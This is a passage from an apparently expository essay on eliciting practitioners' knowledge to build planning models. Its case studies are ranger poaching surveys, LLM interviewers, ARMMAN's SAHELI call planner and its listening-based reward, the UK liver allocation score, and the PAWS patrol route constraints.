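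DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes a related approach at a large, unnamed manufacturer. His team offered production planners several plans, all within a few per cent of the best possible score. The planners could see, for instance, that the third-best plan gave up 0.3 per cent of margin but avoided a troublesome changeover on the production line. If that was the main difference, anyone who chose it showed that avoiding the changeover was worth at least that much to them.

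The quickest way to find a missing constraint is to have people criticize a draft plan, and the developers interviewed for *It Was a Magical Box* relied on this. They solve the current model, show the plan to the people who would carry it out, and ask what is wrong with it. Then they record the reason for each objection, change the model and solve it again. Staff raised several objections to DeJans's first optimal plan. One disliked the sequence of changeovers, and another doubted that an unreliable supplier could increase its output smoothly. The plan also moved production up and down from month to month to increase profit, and staff objected, "You cannot jerk a plant around like that." They had always smoothed their plans by hand but hadn't listed this as an aim, because to them it was common sense.

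But a draft exposes only the constraints it breaks. If the draft proposes A and B, the caseworker has nothing to object to, and the gap stays hidden until B is no longer on the list. Builders should therefore show people several very different drafts, including some they expect to be bad.

### Ranger questionnaires in north-east China

Sometimes a builder needs practitioners' knowledge in bulk, to train a model whose predictions will guide the plan. In *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching*, Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict where poachers set snares in the Huang Ni He reserve. They divided the reserve into a grid. In an average year, rangers found signs of poaching in about 30 cells, patrolled another 9,300 without finding any, and did not patrol 44,500. Some of the 9,300 may also have contained snares, because rangers can miss well-hidden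 ones.

Rangers and site managers knew things that were not in these records, but they could not score about 75,000 cells one by one. The researchers used k-means clustering to group cells with similar features, such as slope and distance from the nearest river, village or road. They asked local experts to rate the poaching threat in each of 40 groups from 1 to 10, then repeated the exercise with 50 groups, for 90 ratings in all. The experts had suggested 40 to 50 as a number they could rate consistently. Each cell received the lower of its two ratings. Unpatrolled cells rated 6 or higher went into the training data as if rangers had found poaching there.

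The benefit was small. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cells that really had poaching with the share of poached cells that the model flagged. Their basic model scored 0.219. Adding the experts' ratings alone cut this to 0.087, because the model raised far more false alarms. The researchers also treated a sample of unpatrolled cells as safe, on the theory that rangers mostly avoid areas where they expect no poaching. This brought the score to 0.223, and adding the ratings as well brought it to 0.227. Another accuracy measure improved by about 10 per cent. Results varied a lot between test runs, so the 0.004 gain from adding the ratings is very weak evidence that they helped.

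The researchers also asked the experts for rules stating what range of each feature indicated a high threat. The experts gave ranges for 11 features but found it difficult to say how confident they were in each, because so much depended on other factors. Some of the ranges did not match the records. For example, the experts associated high threat with being close to a river, but the snare finds did not show that pattern. The researchers kept only the four ranges that fitted best, but the F1 score still fell from 0.223 to 0.189.

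The experts' knowledge was therefore more useful when they rated whole places than when they stated rules about one feature at a time. This fits Polanyi's view that skilled people know the particulars through the whole. The experts' rules may also have been better than they seemed, since the records covered only places that rangers had chosen to search.

In a two-day test in October 2017, rangers found 22 snares along two routes through rarely patrolled areas flagged by the model. Over the following winter, 34 more patrols found only 7, which the rangers attributed to China's tougher stance on poaching that year. However, both tests used an earlier version of the model without the experts' ratings, so they don't show whether the questionnaires helped. Neither test included comparison patrols to show what rangers would have found without the model.

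### Language models as interviewers

Good interviews take a lot of time, so an automated interviewer would be very useful. Language models can ask sensible follow-up questions and keep people engaged, though their performance varies with the model and the situation, according to the research reviewed in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026). *LLMREI* (2025), which tested them on interviews about software requirements, warns that they can put invented information into their questions and summaries. A text interviewer also can't see a practitioner hesitate before she says "usually", and that hesitation may be the only sign of an exception.

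The clearest evidence about what such interviews miss comes from people talking about themselves, not their jobs. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It was right 40.0 per cent of the time with the full transcript and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer was right 40.7 per cent of the time. Twenty-six people answered both four fixed follow-up questions and others that the interviewer tailored to them. For these people, the tailored questions were no more useful than the fixed ones.

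Another model then reviewed 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85 per cent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. Better interviewing might have prevented some of these errors, but a better predictor would not have helped much. People had talked about their values and fears in general terms but had rarely said what they would do when two obligations conflicted.

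Su and colleagues suggest asking people what they did in past situations that closely resemble the decision, and making them choose between competing aims. This is similar to the critical decision method and pairwise comparison. Their four fixed questions partly followed this advice but did not improve the predictions, so the advice still needs testing.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested what a language model could learn from experts' behaviour instead of their explanations. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors, using cognitive task analysis, to produce a three-step guide to answering a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations with experts' replies and had it write a guide. Then 456 novices replied to pupils' mistakes, using different guides or none. Novices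 who used GPT-4o's guide came about half a point closer to the experts, on a ten-point scale, than those who used the guide from the interviews.

Most of that difference came from how caring the replies were. In the interview guide, encouraging the pupil was one option in a list of ten. GPT-4o's guide made acknowledging the pupil's effort a separate step. The tutors may have encouraged pupils so automatically that they barely mentioned it.

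GPT-4o also did the scoring, and in a related test it rated its own replies, written with this guide, above those of the human experts. The scores may therefore partly reflect the model's own preferences. But a guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the interview guide, so on this measure the interviews with four experts did not improve on the teaching guidance the model could write without them.

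Researchers could run a fair test on practitioners by repeating the surgical studies with a language model asking the questions. *SparkMe* (2026) already scores an AI interviewer's notes against a list of known facts, counting only what the notes state explicitly. As with the surgeons' checklists, this score leaves out anything that isn't on the list.

### Checking that a stated rule is still true

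Practitioners can also state a rule clearly and be wrong about it. DeJans once watched a supply planner spend 45 minutes making a plan respect a supplier's minimum order. The agreement had expired two quarters earlier. The planner had once got into trouble over it and didn't want to risk that again. DeJans calls outdated rules like this "ghost constraints". Better interviews would have recorded the rule more accurately without revealing that it was out of date.

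The builder should first check where the rule comes from by asking who set it, where it is written down, when anyone last confirmed it and what happened the last time somebody broke it. Checking the contract would have ruled out the supplier minimum in minutes.

An analyst can also check the rules against each other. At one meeting, DeJans heard that a plant had to make at least 600 units of a popular product, that no product could exceed 40 per cent of the plant's output, and that the plant could make at most 1,000 units in total. Since 40 per cent of 1,000 is 400, no plan could satisfy all three rules. Staff had worked around this for years by adjusting a forecast or pressing a supplier. Many optimisation programs can identify the smallest set of conflicting constraints. When DeJans showed staff these three, one conceded that the 600-unit minimum might be flexible if some deliveries could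 wait a month.

The third check is how much the rule costs. The builder can solve the model with and without the rule, or let the planner break it at a penalty, and compare the plans. A procurement manager at DeJans's company learned this way that a minimum purchase agreed three years earlier was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars every planning cycle, and removed it that afternoon.

How much a rule worsens the result is a good guide to which rules to check first, but it doesn't show whether a rule is real. The interpreter rule is real even though it loses the caseworker's agency a point. The calculation also ignores any benefit missing from the objective. Buying more than the contract requires might keep a supplier willing to help in a shortage, and DeJans notes that supply staff had informal, unwritten understandings. His article is one practitioner's account of a single company,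 so it provides good examples of these checks but can't show how often they would remove a rule worth keeping.

If no document settles the question, the builder has to ask the other party, or try breaking the rule once where a mistake would be easy to undo. To check the caseworker's rule, the builder would phone the interpreter, who may have started taking a second booking months ago.

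## Choosing the quantity to maximise

In the caseworker's example, the agency had already scored each visit, and the planner took the scores as given. In a real project, somebody has to produce the scores, and choosing them badly can affect every plan because the objective determines which of the permitted plans ranks highest.

SAHELI was a planner that chose each week which mothers should get a phone call from health workers at the Indian non-profit ARMMAN. Its public record is unusually full. Its builders published the model, the trials and, later, a criticism of their own objective, and ethnographers spent six weeks watching the staff who used it.

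### Thirty seconds of listening

ARMMAN's mMitra programme phones pregnant women and new mothers each week with a recorded message timed to the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), an account of the whole five-year project, reports that about 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Roughly 22 per cent drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but the workers have time to phone only a small share of the women. In the first trial, they made about 225 calls a week to a group of 7,668.

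The builders began with a program that predicted who was likely to drop out. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that such a program can flag too many women at once and gives no guidance on whom to call this week. It can also flag women whom a call would not help, such as a woman who is very likely to stop listening because her home has no phone signal. The useful quantity to maximise is therefore how much difference a call would make.

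They replaced the prediction program with a restless bandit model. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the classic problem is choosing which of several machines' arms to pull. Here each woman is an arm, and pulling it means calling her. The bandit is "restless" because women start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them.

A woman's state in a given week is 1 if she listened to more than 30 seconds of at least one message, and 0 if she did not. Four probabilities describe her: the chance that she listens next week, depending on whether she listened this week and whether she gets a call. The reward equals the state, so the planner earns one point for every woman who listens in every week. It maximises the total

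Σₜ βᵗ Σᵢ sᵢ(t), with at most K calls a week,

where sᵢ(t) is woman i's state in week t. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, makes later weeks count for less than earlier ones.

ARMMAN had too few past calls to any one woman to estimate how she would respond. Mate and colleagues therefore sorted past participants into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns, and assigned each new woman to a cluster using her registration details, such as age, education and income.

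### What a call is worth

With thousands of women, there are too many combinations of states for a computer to find the exact best policy. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988. Applied here, it considers each woman separately and adds an imaginary bonus to the score for every week in which nobody calls her. Calling her is worthwhile only if the bonus is small enough, and her Whittle index is the bonus at which calling and not calling are equally good. Each week the planner ranks the women by their index and picks the top K.

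A simplified case shows what goes into the index. Suppose that calls have no effect on women who are already listening. A woman who isn't listening has a chance q of starting again next week without a call, and q + d with one. A woman who is listening has a chance p of still listening a week later. Let D be the value of having her listening now instead of not listening, counting this week and all later ones. It consists of one point this week plus whatever part of the advantage lasts into the next:

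D = 1 + β(p − q)D, so D = 1 / (1 − β(p − q)).

A call adds d to her chance of having that advantage next week, so her index is βdD.

Suppose two women have both stopped listening, with β = 0.9 and d = 0.2 for each. The first is slow to change her habits, with q = 0.1 and p = 0.9, which gives an index of about 0.64. The second has an even chance of listening each week, whatever she did the week before, which gives an index of 0.18. The call has the same effect on both women next week, but it is worth over three times as much for the first because the effect lasts. In simulations, Mate and colleagues found that a policy based only on the week ahead could do worse than choosing women at random.

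### Two trials of listening

The first trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 women and lasted seven weeks. One group got calls chosen by the planner, and another got the same number in order of enrolment (round-robin). The third got only the calls they requested from ARMMAN. Listening normally declines over time, so Mate and colleagues counted "engagement drops", the weeks of listening lost compared with the start of the trial.

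The group without extra calls had 1,944 drops. The planner group had 622 fewer, or 32 per cent (p = 0.044), while the round-robin group had 101 fewer, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.74). The difference between the planner and round-robin groups was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.098). The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the planner's calls reduced drops, but weaker evidence that its choice of women was better than round-robin. At 225 calls a week, the gain was about 0.4 extra weeks of listening per call, though women phoned near the end of the trial had little time to show an effect.

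For the second trial, the builders switched to decision-focused learning. The earlier method trained a model to predict listening as accurately as possible and then ranked the women. That training penalised all prediction errors, including harmless ones about women nowhere near the top of the list. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to maximise how much listening the resulting call list would have produced in past data.

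This trial ran for six weeks with 9,000 women in three equal groups. Two of the groups each got a total of 300 calls a week, and the third got none. Verma and colleagues report that decision-focused learning cut engagement drops by 31 per cent compared with no calls, and the older approach cut them by 10 per cent. They give no p-values for these figures. SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022 and reached more than 350,000 mothers.

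Decision-focused learning fitted the predictions more closely to the planner's objective. It could not correct any mismatch between that objective and the mothers' health, because both versions of the planner aimed to maximise how much the mothers listened.

### From listening to health

Listening was a reasonable proxy to start with, because a three-year randomised trial of the messages had found benefits for birth weight, infant feeding and immunisation. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to test whether the extra listening that SAHELI produced had similar benefits. Women in the group that got calls generally gave better answers to a health survey, but the difference could have been due to chance.

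A later, larger study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), enrolled 34,453 women in three cohorts and randomly assigned half of each cohort to be eligible for calls. The researchers also ran the planner on the other half to identify the women it would have chosen. Months later, interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in asked women in both groups about their health. They reached 701 of the 1,496 eligible women who had taken a call and 850 of the 1,901 in the comparison group, so more than half of each group is missing from the results.

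Dasgupta and colleagues highlight three questions:

| Survey question | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron tablets after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium tablets after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three differences as statistically significant, although the result for iron misses the usual threshold. They found no significant difference between the groups on 19 other questions. With 22 questions, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05, and this study had two. The figures come from the first two cohorts only. The third showed no significant difference, which they attribute to its higher listening from the start.

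The result with the lowest p-value is also hard to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a sign that mothers were better informed, but it may instead reflect heavier babies or chance. In both groups, 99 per cent said they knew their baby's weight, and the scoring counted only "2.5" or "more than 2.5" (presumably kilograms) as correct. A mother who accurately reported a smaller baby would apparently have scored zero.

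The groups may also have differed because the group with calls included only women who had answered the health worker's call, while the comparison group included women who might never have answered. The researchers matched women with similar Whittle indices, but this may not remove the difference. I would call the study weak evidence that engagement leads to healthier behaviour, though Verma and colleagues say it confirmed this. The study also compared calls with no calls, so it can't show that the planner's choice of women was better for health than a round-robin list.

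### What the reward left out

A proxy can be sound on average and still produce a bad ranking. SAHELI compares women with each other, so its objective works well only if a week of listening does about as much good for one woman as for another, which ARMMAN's staff did not believe.

Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) report in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* that interviews showed the planner was giving similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. ARMMAN used a simple risk score, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone, and had found that it closely tracked later health. Many of the calls were going to women with a score of 0 or 1. Staff thought these women had other people and resources to rely on, so a call mattered less to them.

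Suppose a health worker has time for one call. A call would raise the chance of listening by 0.3 for a low-risk mother and by 0.2 for a high-risk one, and the effect would last equally long for both. If each week of listening counts for one point, calling the low-risk mother scores higher, by 0.3 to 0.2. If the high-risk mother's weeks count for two points each, calling her scores higher, by 0.4 to 0.3. The choice switches to the high-risk mother once the weight on her weeks exceeds 1.5. Only that weight differs between the two cases. Even with a perfectly accurate model, the original reward would favour the low-risk mother. A builder could use pairwise comparisons to find a manager's own weight, as with the caseworker's free hours.

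ARMMAN did not hide its concern for poorer women. When Dasgupta and colleagues carried out the inconclusive survey, they interviewed only women who met at least one of the three risk criteria, because the programme existed mainly for those with the fewest resources. This aim shaped the evaluation but was not included in the reward. The omission may be an example of what Collins calls mismatched salience. ARMMAN's staff perhaps saw no need to say that poorer women mattered more, and the engineers had a definition of engagement that seemed complete.

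Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues (2023), in *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, found other things that the reward did not capture. They disguise the organisations' names, but one of them works at ARMMAN and their description of the system matches SAHELI. The team carried out 24 interviews and about 90 hours of observation in Mumbai in 2022. They did not interview the mothers about the planner, so these findings reflect the staff's perspective.

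Some of the women on the weekly list had miscarried or lost a baby and were still getting messages about pregnancy or infant care. Many had struggled to opt out. One hospital supervisor reached a man whose wife had died in childbirth, and who was still getting the messages because the registered number was his. The callers comforted the women and stopped the messages, and staff considered this one of the most valuable results of the calls. It adds nothing to the reward, because a woman who has left the programme can't listen to its messages.

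His case also shows that the planner's state did not reliably reflect whether the mother heard the messages. A call centre team leader estimated that husbands answered about 40 per cent of the live calls. Some husbands recorded the messages and played them to their wives later. The planner's data recorded how long a call lasted but not who heard it, so 30 seconds with a husband who passed nothing on counted the same as 30 seconds with the mother.

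The objective also left out the callers' morale. Women who had stopped listening were often hard to reach, and unanswered calls discouraged the callers. "Today, none of my calls are connecting!" one complained. As a compromise, the planner excluded women who had never answered a call, on the assumption that their numbers were dead. Some of these women may instead have had poor signal or a shared phone, and such women were among those the staff most wanted to reach.

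Even a reward weighted by risk would have relied partly on guesses if it gave extra points for low income. When registering a woman, most hospital supervisors estimated her income from her husband's job, or from their impression of her and her phone, rather than asking her. ARMMAN later changed the form to ask for the husband's occupation instead of income.

Staff did not agree on what counted as success. A programme manager wanted to know how many women the calls had kept from dropping out. The organisation also tracked the share of calls that women answered, and the callers cared about what happened in the conversation. In early results from a later trial, the planner had a smaller advantage over round-robin than in the first trial. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the newer model may have been choosing more marginalised women, whose listening was harder to increase. If so, the planner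 had improved by the staff's standards even though it appeared worse on the official measure.

### Instructions instead of weights

Risk was only one of the things staff cared about, and Jain and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward by hand that covered them all. Their alternative, WHIRL, learns the reward from a manager's instructions. It is a form of inverse optimisation, which infers an objective from decisions that people consider good. Usually an expert supplies the decisions, but nobody can say which of 2,127 women should get a call in each of ten weeks. WHIRL asks for something a manager can provide:

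1. The manager looks at summaries of who got calls over the past ten weeks, broken down by risk, education, language and so on.
2. She gives an instruction about whole groups, such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3".
3. The program edits the past record to match. Week by week, it takes calls away from randomly chosen women in the first groups and gives them to women in the second.
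4. It then searches for rewards, which may differ for each woman and each state, that would have made the planner likely to produce the edited record.
5. It simulates the next ten weeks under the old and new rewards. The manager sees who would gain and lose calls, and either approves the change or gives another instruction.

Jain and colleagues tested WHIRL on ARMMAN's 2021 records, with 71 calls a week. They compared it with a reward written by hand, which gave a low-risk woman 0.3 points whether she listened or not, and a high-risk woman 1 point for listening and 0 otherwise. Calling a low-risk woman could not increase the reward, so the calls moved to high-risk women as intended. But 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of ever getting a call, compared with 7 under WHIRL.

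The hand-written reward failed because it still counted only listening. Among the high-risk women, the planner kept choosing those whose listening a call was most likely to change, and the rest never reached the top of the list. ARMMAN's staff wanted to spread the calls across the women who needed them, and the reward had no term for that. Skipping women who won't respond would make sense if the calls were meant only to increase listening.

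WHIRL's more even spread came only partly from the manager. She asked for calls to move between groups but did not say how to share them within a group. The program shared them at random when it edited the record, and the new rewards reproduced that pattern. The default was sensible, but it was a decision about fairness that the builders had made before she gave any instruction. Jain and colleagues describe only one hand-written reward, and it was rather extreme. A milder weight for high-risk women, combined with a limit on repeat calls, might have done much better.

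Jain and colleagues also tested more complicated aims. The messages repeat important advice, so a woman who hears one in three may miss little, but one who misses three in a row may miss something essential. The researchers extended the state to cover the past three weeks, and a manager's instruction moved calls towards women who had heard none of the three messages or were close to that point. WHIRL also increased calls to women who had missed only the latest message, which was not part of the instruction. The researchers think this happened because these women were only one step away from a state that worried the manager.

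In the simulations, one instruction to change priorities gave 25 per cent more calls to less educated mothers and raised their listening by 0.4 per cent. It also gave 54 per cent more calls to mothers without their own phones, whose listening rose by 1 per cent. The gains were small partly because only about one woman in 30 got a call in any week, so even a large shift in calls had little effect on a whole group. With gains this small, the case for moving the calls depends heavily on how much more a week of listening is worth to these mothers than to others, or on benefits of a conversation that the listening figures don't capture.

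ARMMAN does not seem to have put WHIRL into use. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it needed more work before deployment, including tests with managers in different Indian states. The 2026 history by Verma and colleagues does not mention WHIRL and still gives the reward as 1 for listening and 0 otherwise. The simulation shows that managers' instructions can change a planner's priorities, but no results from real calls show whether mothers would be better off.

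### Five years of survival

The quantity a planner maximises also has a built-in time limit or discount, which can matter as much as the choice of proxy. British liver transplants are the clearest example. Until 2018, the health service offered most donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, a computer now ranks patients across the country for each liver donated after brain death. The scheme was meant to gain more years of life from the livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

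For most adult patients, the ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as

score = M2 − M1,

where M2 is the patient's estimated survival over the next five years with this particular liver and M1 is the estimated survival over the same period on the waiting list. Like the Whittle index, it measures the difference an action would make. Before the scheme began, its designers simulated the alternatives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe testing allocation by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the combined score. Ranking by M1 favours those who would die soonest without a transplant, and ranking by M2 favours those who would do best after one.

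The score counts only the next five years. A constructed example with invented figures shows what this can do:

| Patient's age | Years lived in the next five without a transplant | Years lived in the next five with one | Score | Years gained over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 37 |
| 65 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain 27 more years from it. The score counts only the first five years after surgery, and most of what a young patient stands to gain comes later. If patients have similar prospects for those five years, their ranking depends almost entirely on how long each could survive without a transplant, so a young person whose body copes better with the disease ranks low.

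SAHELI's discount factor also gives the future less weight, but it does so gradually, whereas the liver score counts the fifth year in full and the sixth not at all. At the 0.99 a week that Jain and colleagues used, a week of listening a year from now counts for about 59 per cent of a week now.

One argument for a short horizon is that survival forecasts become less reliable further into the future. Another is that counting every remaining year would rank most older patients below most younger ones, even when the older patients were about to die. The scheme also achieved some of what its designers wanted. After it began, short-term mortality on the waiting list fell and death rates became more equal across age groups, while the allocation of livers shifted from younger patients to older ones.

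The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, argue that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they become, and that technical choices which look minor can decide who lives. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission by patient groups, quotes research in which the predicted benefit was greater for older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list than for many younger patients with severe disease. Doctors, including Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), have also raised concerns. Their letter to the Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation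 scheme*, calls for more transparency.

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. Its own monitoring gives this some support. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, in the period before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults waiting for a non-emergency transplant died or became too ill for one within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The comparison is difficult because the pandemic disrupted transplants for part of that time. The overall rate also doesn't show who gets the livers, which is what the complaint is about.

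Monitoring showed that the score had unintentionally caused a separate problem for people on the list with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. The health service adjusted the algorithm, but in September 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

The health service also updated the estimates used to calculate the score in October 2022. In May 2023, after a discussion in the monitoring committee, it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. That factor was statistically significant, so the committee presumably had a reason other than predictive accuracy for removing it.

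A broader review began in 2025. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to help decide whether the scheme should change. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant was still evaluating what changes the review required. None of the revisions listed in its October 2025 monitoring report changes the five-year horizon.

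## Writing the constraints

A planner with a sensible objective can still choose a plan that nobody can carry out. In 2014 the patrol planner PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) drew a route for rangers in Uganda that went straight through a body of water. Its builders then turned what rangers know about moving through a forest into inequalities, penalties and a new kind of map. The paper *PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) describes both the failures and the repairs.

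### Rangers, poachers and a grid

PAWS treats poaching as a game. It divides a park into square cells, and a poacher picks one cell to set snares in. The rangers cannot search every cell, and if they always searched the same ones, poachers would learn to avoid them. The planner's decision variables are therefore the coverages c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, where cᵢ is the probability that rangers protect cell i on a given day.

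The model assumes that the poacher has watched the rangers long enough to know the coverages. On average, setting snares in cell i is worth

(1 − cᵢ)Rᵢ − cᵢPᵢ

to him, where Rᵢ is his reward if the rangers are elsewhere and Pᵢ is his penalty if they protect the cell. The reward depends mostly on how many animals live there. Whatever the poacher gains, the rangers lose, so the planner gives more coverage to cells with more animals, but not so much that the other cells become easy targets. Games in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds are called Stackelberg games, and researchers had already used them to plan security at airports and ports and on metro trains.

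PAWS allows for poachers' imperfect judgement, whereas many of those earlier planners assumed an attacker who always finds the best target. It uses a weighted sum of each cell's coverage, reward and penalty to predict how likely a poacher is to choose that cell, and the builders can estimate the weights from data. Every few months, the builders add the latest patrol records and solve a new game.

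### What rangers did with the first routes

The first test took place in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda and lasted three days. The suggested routes ran in straight lines from cell to cell. When a route crossed water, the rangers walked along the edge instead.

In November 2014 the builders tried the planner on a four-day patrol in a Malaysian forest, working with the conservation groups Panthera and Rimba. The land there is much hillier. One planned route went directly north into the next cell, but the change in elevation made this extremely difficult, so the rangers headed north-west, where the slope was gentler.

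Few rangers would have thought to mention that a foot patrol cannot cross a lake, which is another case of Collins's mismatched salience. The builders had also taken their type of model from places where terrain hardly matters. Fang and colleagues were surprised that no earlier work on security games had paid attention to terrain.

The tests revealed three other shortcomings:

- **Uncertain animal numbers.** The planner treated the value of each cell as known and fixed. For the Malaysian test, the builders had calculated the values from six months of sightings and spread them into neighbouring cells to fill the gaps. But animals move around, and their numbers in a cell change with the seasons.
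- **Scale.** Cells a kilometre wide are too coarse to tell a patrol where to walk. Smaller cells give better directions, but the number of possible routes grows exponentially.
- **Feasible routes.** The planner set the coverage of each cell without checking that patrols starting from the camp could deliver it.

To deal with the first problem, the builders replaced each cell's value with a range, which is narrower where rangers have patrolled more. The ARROW algorithm then looks for the coverage with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse a plan turns out than the one the rangers would have chosen if they had known the true values. The other two problems, and the terrain, required changes to the constraints.

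### A coverage plan that no patrol can deliver

Suppose a park is divided into four cells, with the rangers' camp in cell 1, and one team goes out each day. The team chooses among three routes, each of which starts in cell 1 and protects that cell and one other.

The only constraint on a planner that ignores routes is that the four coverages can add up to at most 2, because each patrol protects two cells. If all the cells are equally attractive to poachers, the planner gives each a coverage of 0.5.

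The rangers cannot carry out this plan. Every route starts in cell 1, so the coverage there is 1 on any day they go out. The other three cells need 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, but one patrol a day can supply only 1.

PAWS finds such mistakes with a method called cutting planes:

1. ARROW proposes the best coverage under the constraints it has so far, without considering routes.
2. A second program looks for a mix of routes that would produce this coverage.
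3. If it finds one, the rangers get that mix of routes, with a probability for each.
4. If no mix will do, the program returns an inequality that every real route satisfies and the proposal breaks. ARROW adds the inequality to its constraints and tries again.

In the example, the three routes are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), where a 1 marks a protected cell. In each of them, the first number equals the sum of the other three, so the same is true of any mix. The missing constraint is therefore

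c₁ ≥ c₂ + c₃ + c₄.

The sign is ≥ rather than = to allow for a patrol that never leaves cell 1. The proposal has 0.5 on the left and 1.5 on the right, so it violates the constraint. With the constraint, the best plan has coverages of 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, which the rangers can achieve by taking each route a third of the time. The coverages in Fang and colleagues' illustration are 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, which also violate the constraint.

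Like the caseworker's interpreter rule, the constraint seems to make the plan worse. If a poacher's snares are worth 10 points in an unprotected cell and nothing in a protected one, he can expect 5 points wherever he goes under the first plan. Under the second, he can expect about 6.7 in cells 2, 3 and 4.

Real parks have too many routes to list, about a trillion by Fang and colleagues' estimate, so the second program builds routes a few at a time, favouring places that offer a lot of value for the distance. It stops when it has enough routes either to match the coverage or to prove that no mix of routes can.

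Cutting planes can only express what follows from the routes the model already permits. The program can add c₁ ≥ c₂ + c₃ + c₄ because someone has specified where patrols start. If a lake is missing from the map, the program will accept a route across it.

### Turning effort into distance

Some of the builders joined the Malaysian team on patrol. They found several signs of animals and people along the ridgelines and learned how much extra effort the steep climbs took. Tigers and some other mammals travel along ridgelines and streams, so poachers set traps there. Rangers also find these routes easier to walk than slopes.

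So the builders made what they call a street map. They kept the one-kilometre cells for the game, but divided each into 400 pieces, 50 metres across, to describe the terrain. A program marks pieces in a lake as inaccessible, and pieces on a ridgeline or an earlier patrol track as easily accessible. It then picks points where a patrol can enter or leave each cell and joins them by the easiest paths. A typical cell has about nine points and 80 path segments. This gives rangers detailed directions while keeping the number of routes manageable.

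Using the earlier tracks is a clever way to capture tacit knowledge. Rangers who had found a good way through a valley did not have to describe or even remember it, because their GPS devices had recorded where they walked.

To compare paths, the program converts the effort of each into an equivalent distance on flat ground. For gentle slopes it uses Naismith's rule, a hikers' rule of thumb that adds 8 km for every kilometre of ascent, with some corrections. A 3 km path that climbs 400 metres counts as roughly 3 + 3.2 = 6.2 km, more than half the daily limit of 10 km of flat walking. From 20 degrees the program switches to a formula for hiking speed, and it rules out slopes steeper than 30 degrees.

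Trying out the routes revealed less obvious problems. In an early version of the street map, routes could turn round only at the edge of a cell or at a camp. A patrol sent to a mountaintop might have to walk a short way down the far side to reach the edge of the cell, then climb back up. Fang and colleagues note that this would annoy rangers, who would naturally skip the descent. Adding the mountaintops as route points solved this.

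The builders had also left out the time rangers spend writing down what they see. A loop and a walk out and back along the same path may be equally long, but on the way back the rangers pass signs they have already recorded. Suppose they find 1.3 signs per kilometre, about the rate on PAWS patrols, and spend ten minutes recording each one (an invented figure). Recording then takes about 100 minutes on an 8 km loop, but only about 50 on a walk 4 km out and 4 km back. PAWS patrols averaged four and a half hours a day, so the difference matters. The builders added a separate limit on working time.

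The repaired model treats what the builders learned in several ways:

| What the builders learned | How it entered the model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Foot patrols cannot cross lakes | Inaccessible pieces of the map | Hard limit |
| Very steep ground stops a patrol | No slopes above 30 degrees | Hard limit |
| Patrols start and end at camp | Part of the definition of a route | Hard limit |
| Rangers can walk only so far in a day | At most 10 km of flat-ground distance | Hard limit |
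| Recording signs takes time | Limit on working time | Hard limit |
| Climbing is tiring | Extra distance for ascent | Penalty |
| Crossing a steep hillside is tiring even on the level | Extra distance that grows with the slope | Penalty |
| Ridgelines and streams are easier to follow | Extra distance for leaving them, or a discount for using them | Penalty |
| Rangers skip pointless descents | Mountaintops as route points | New routes to choose from |

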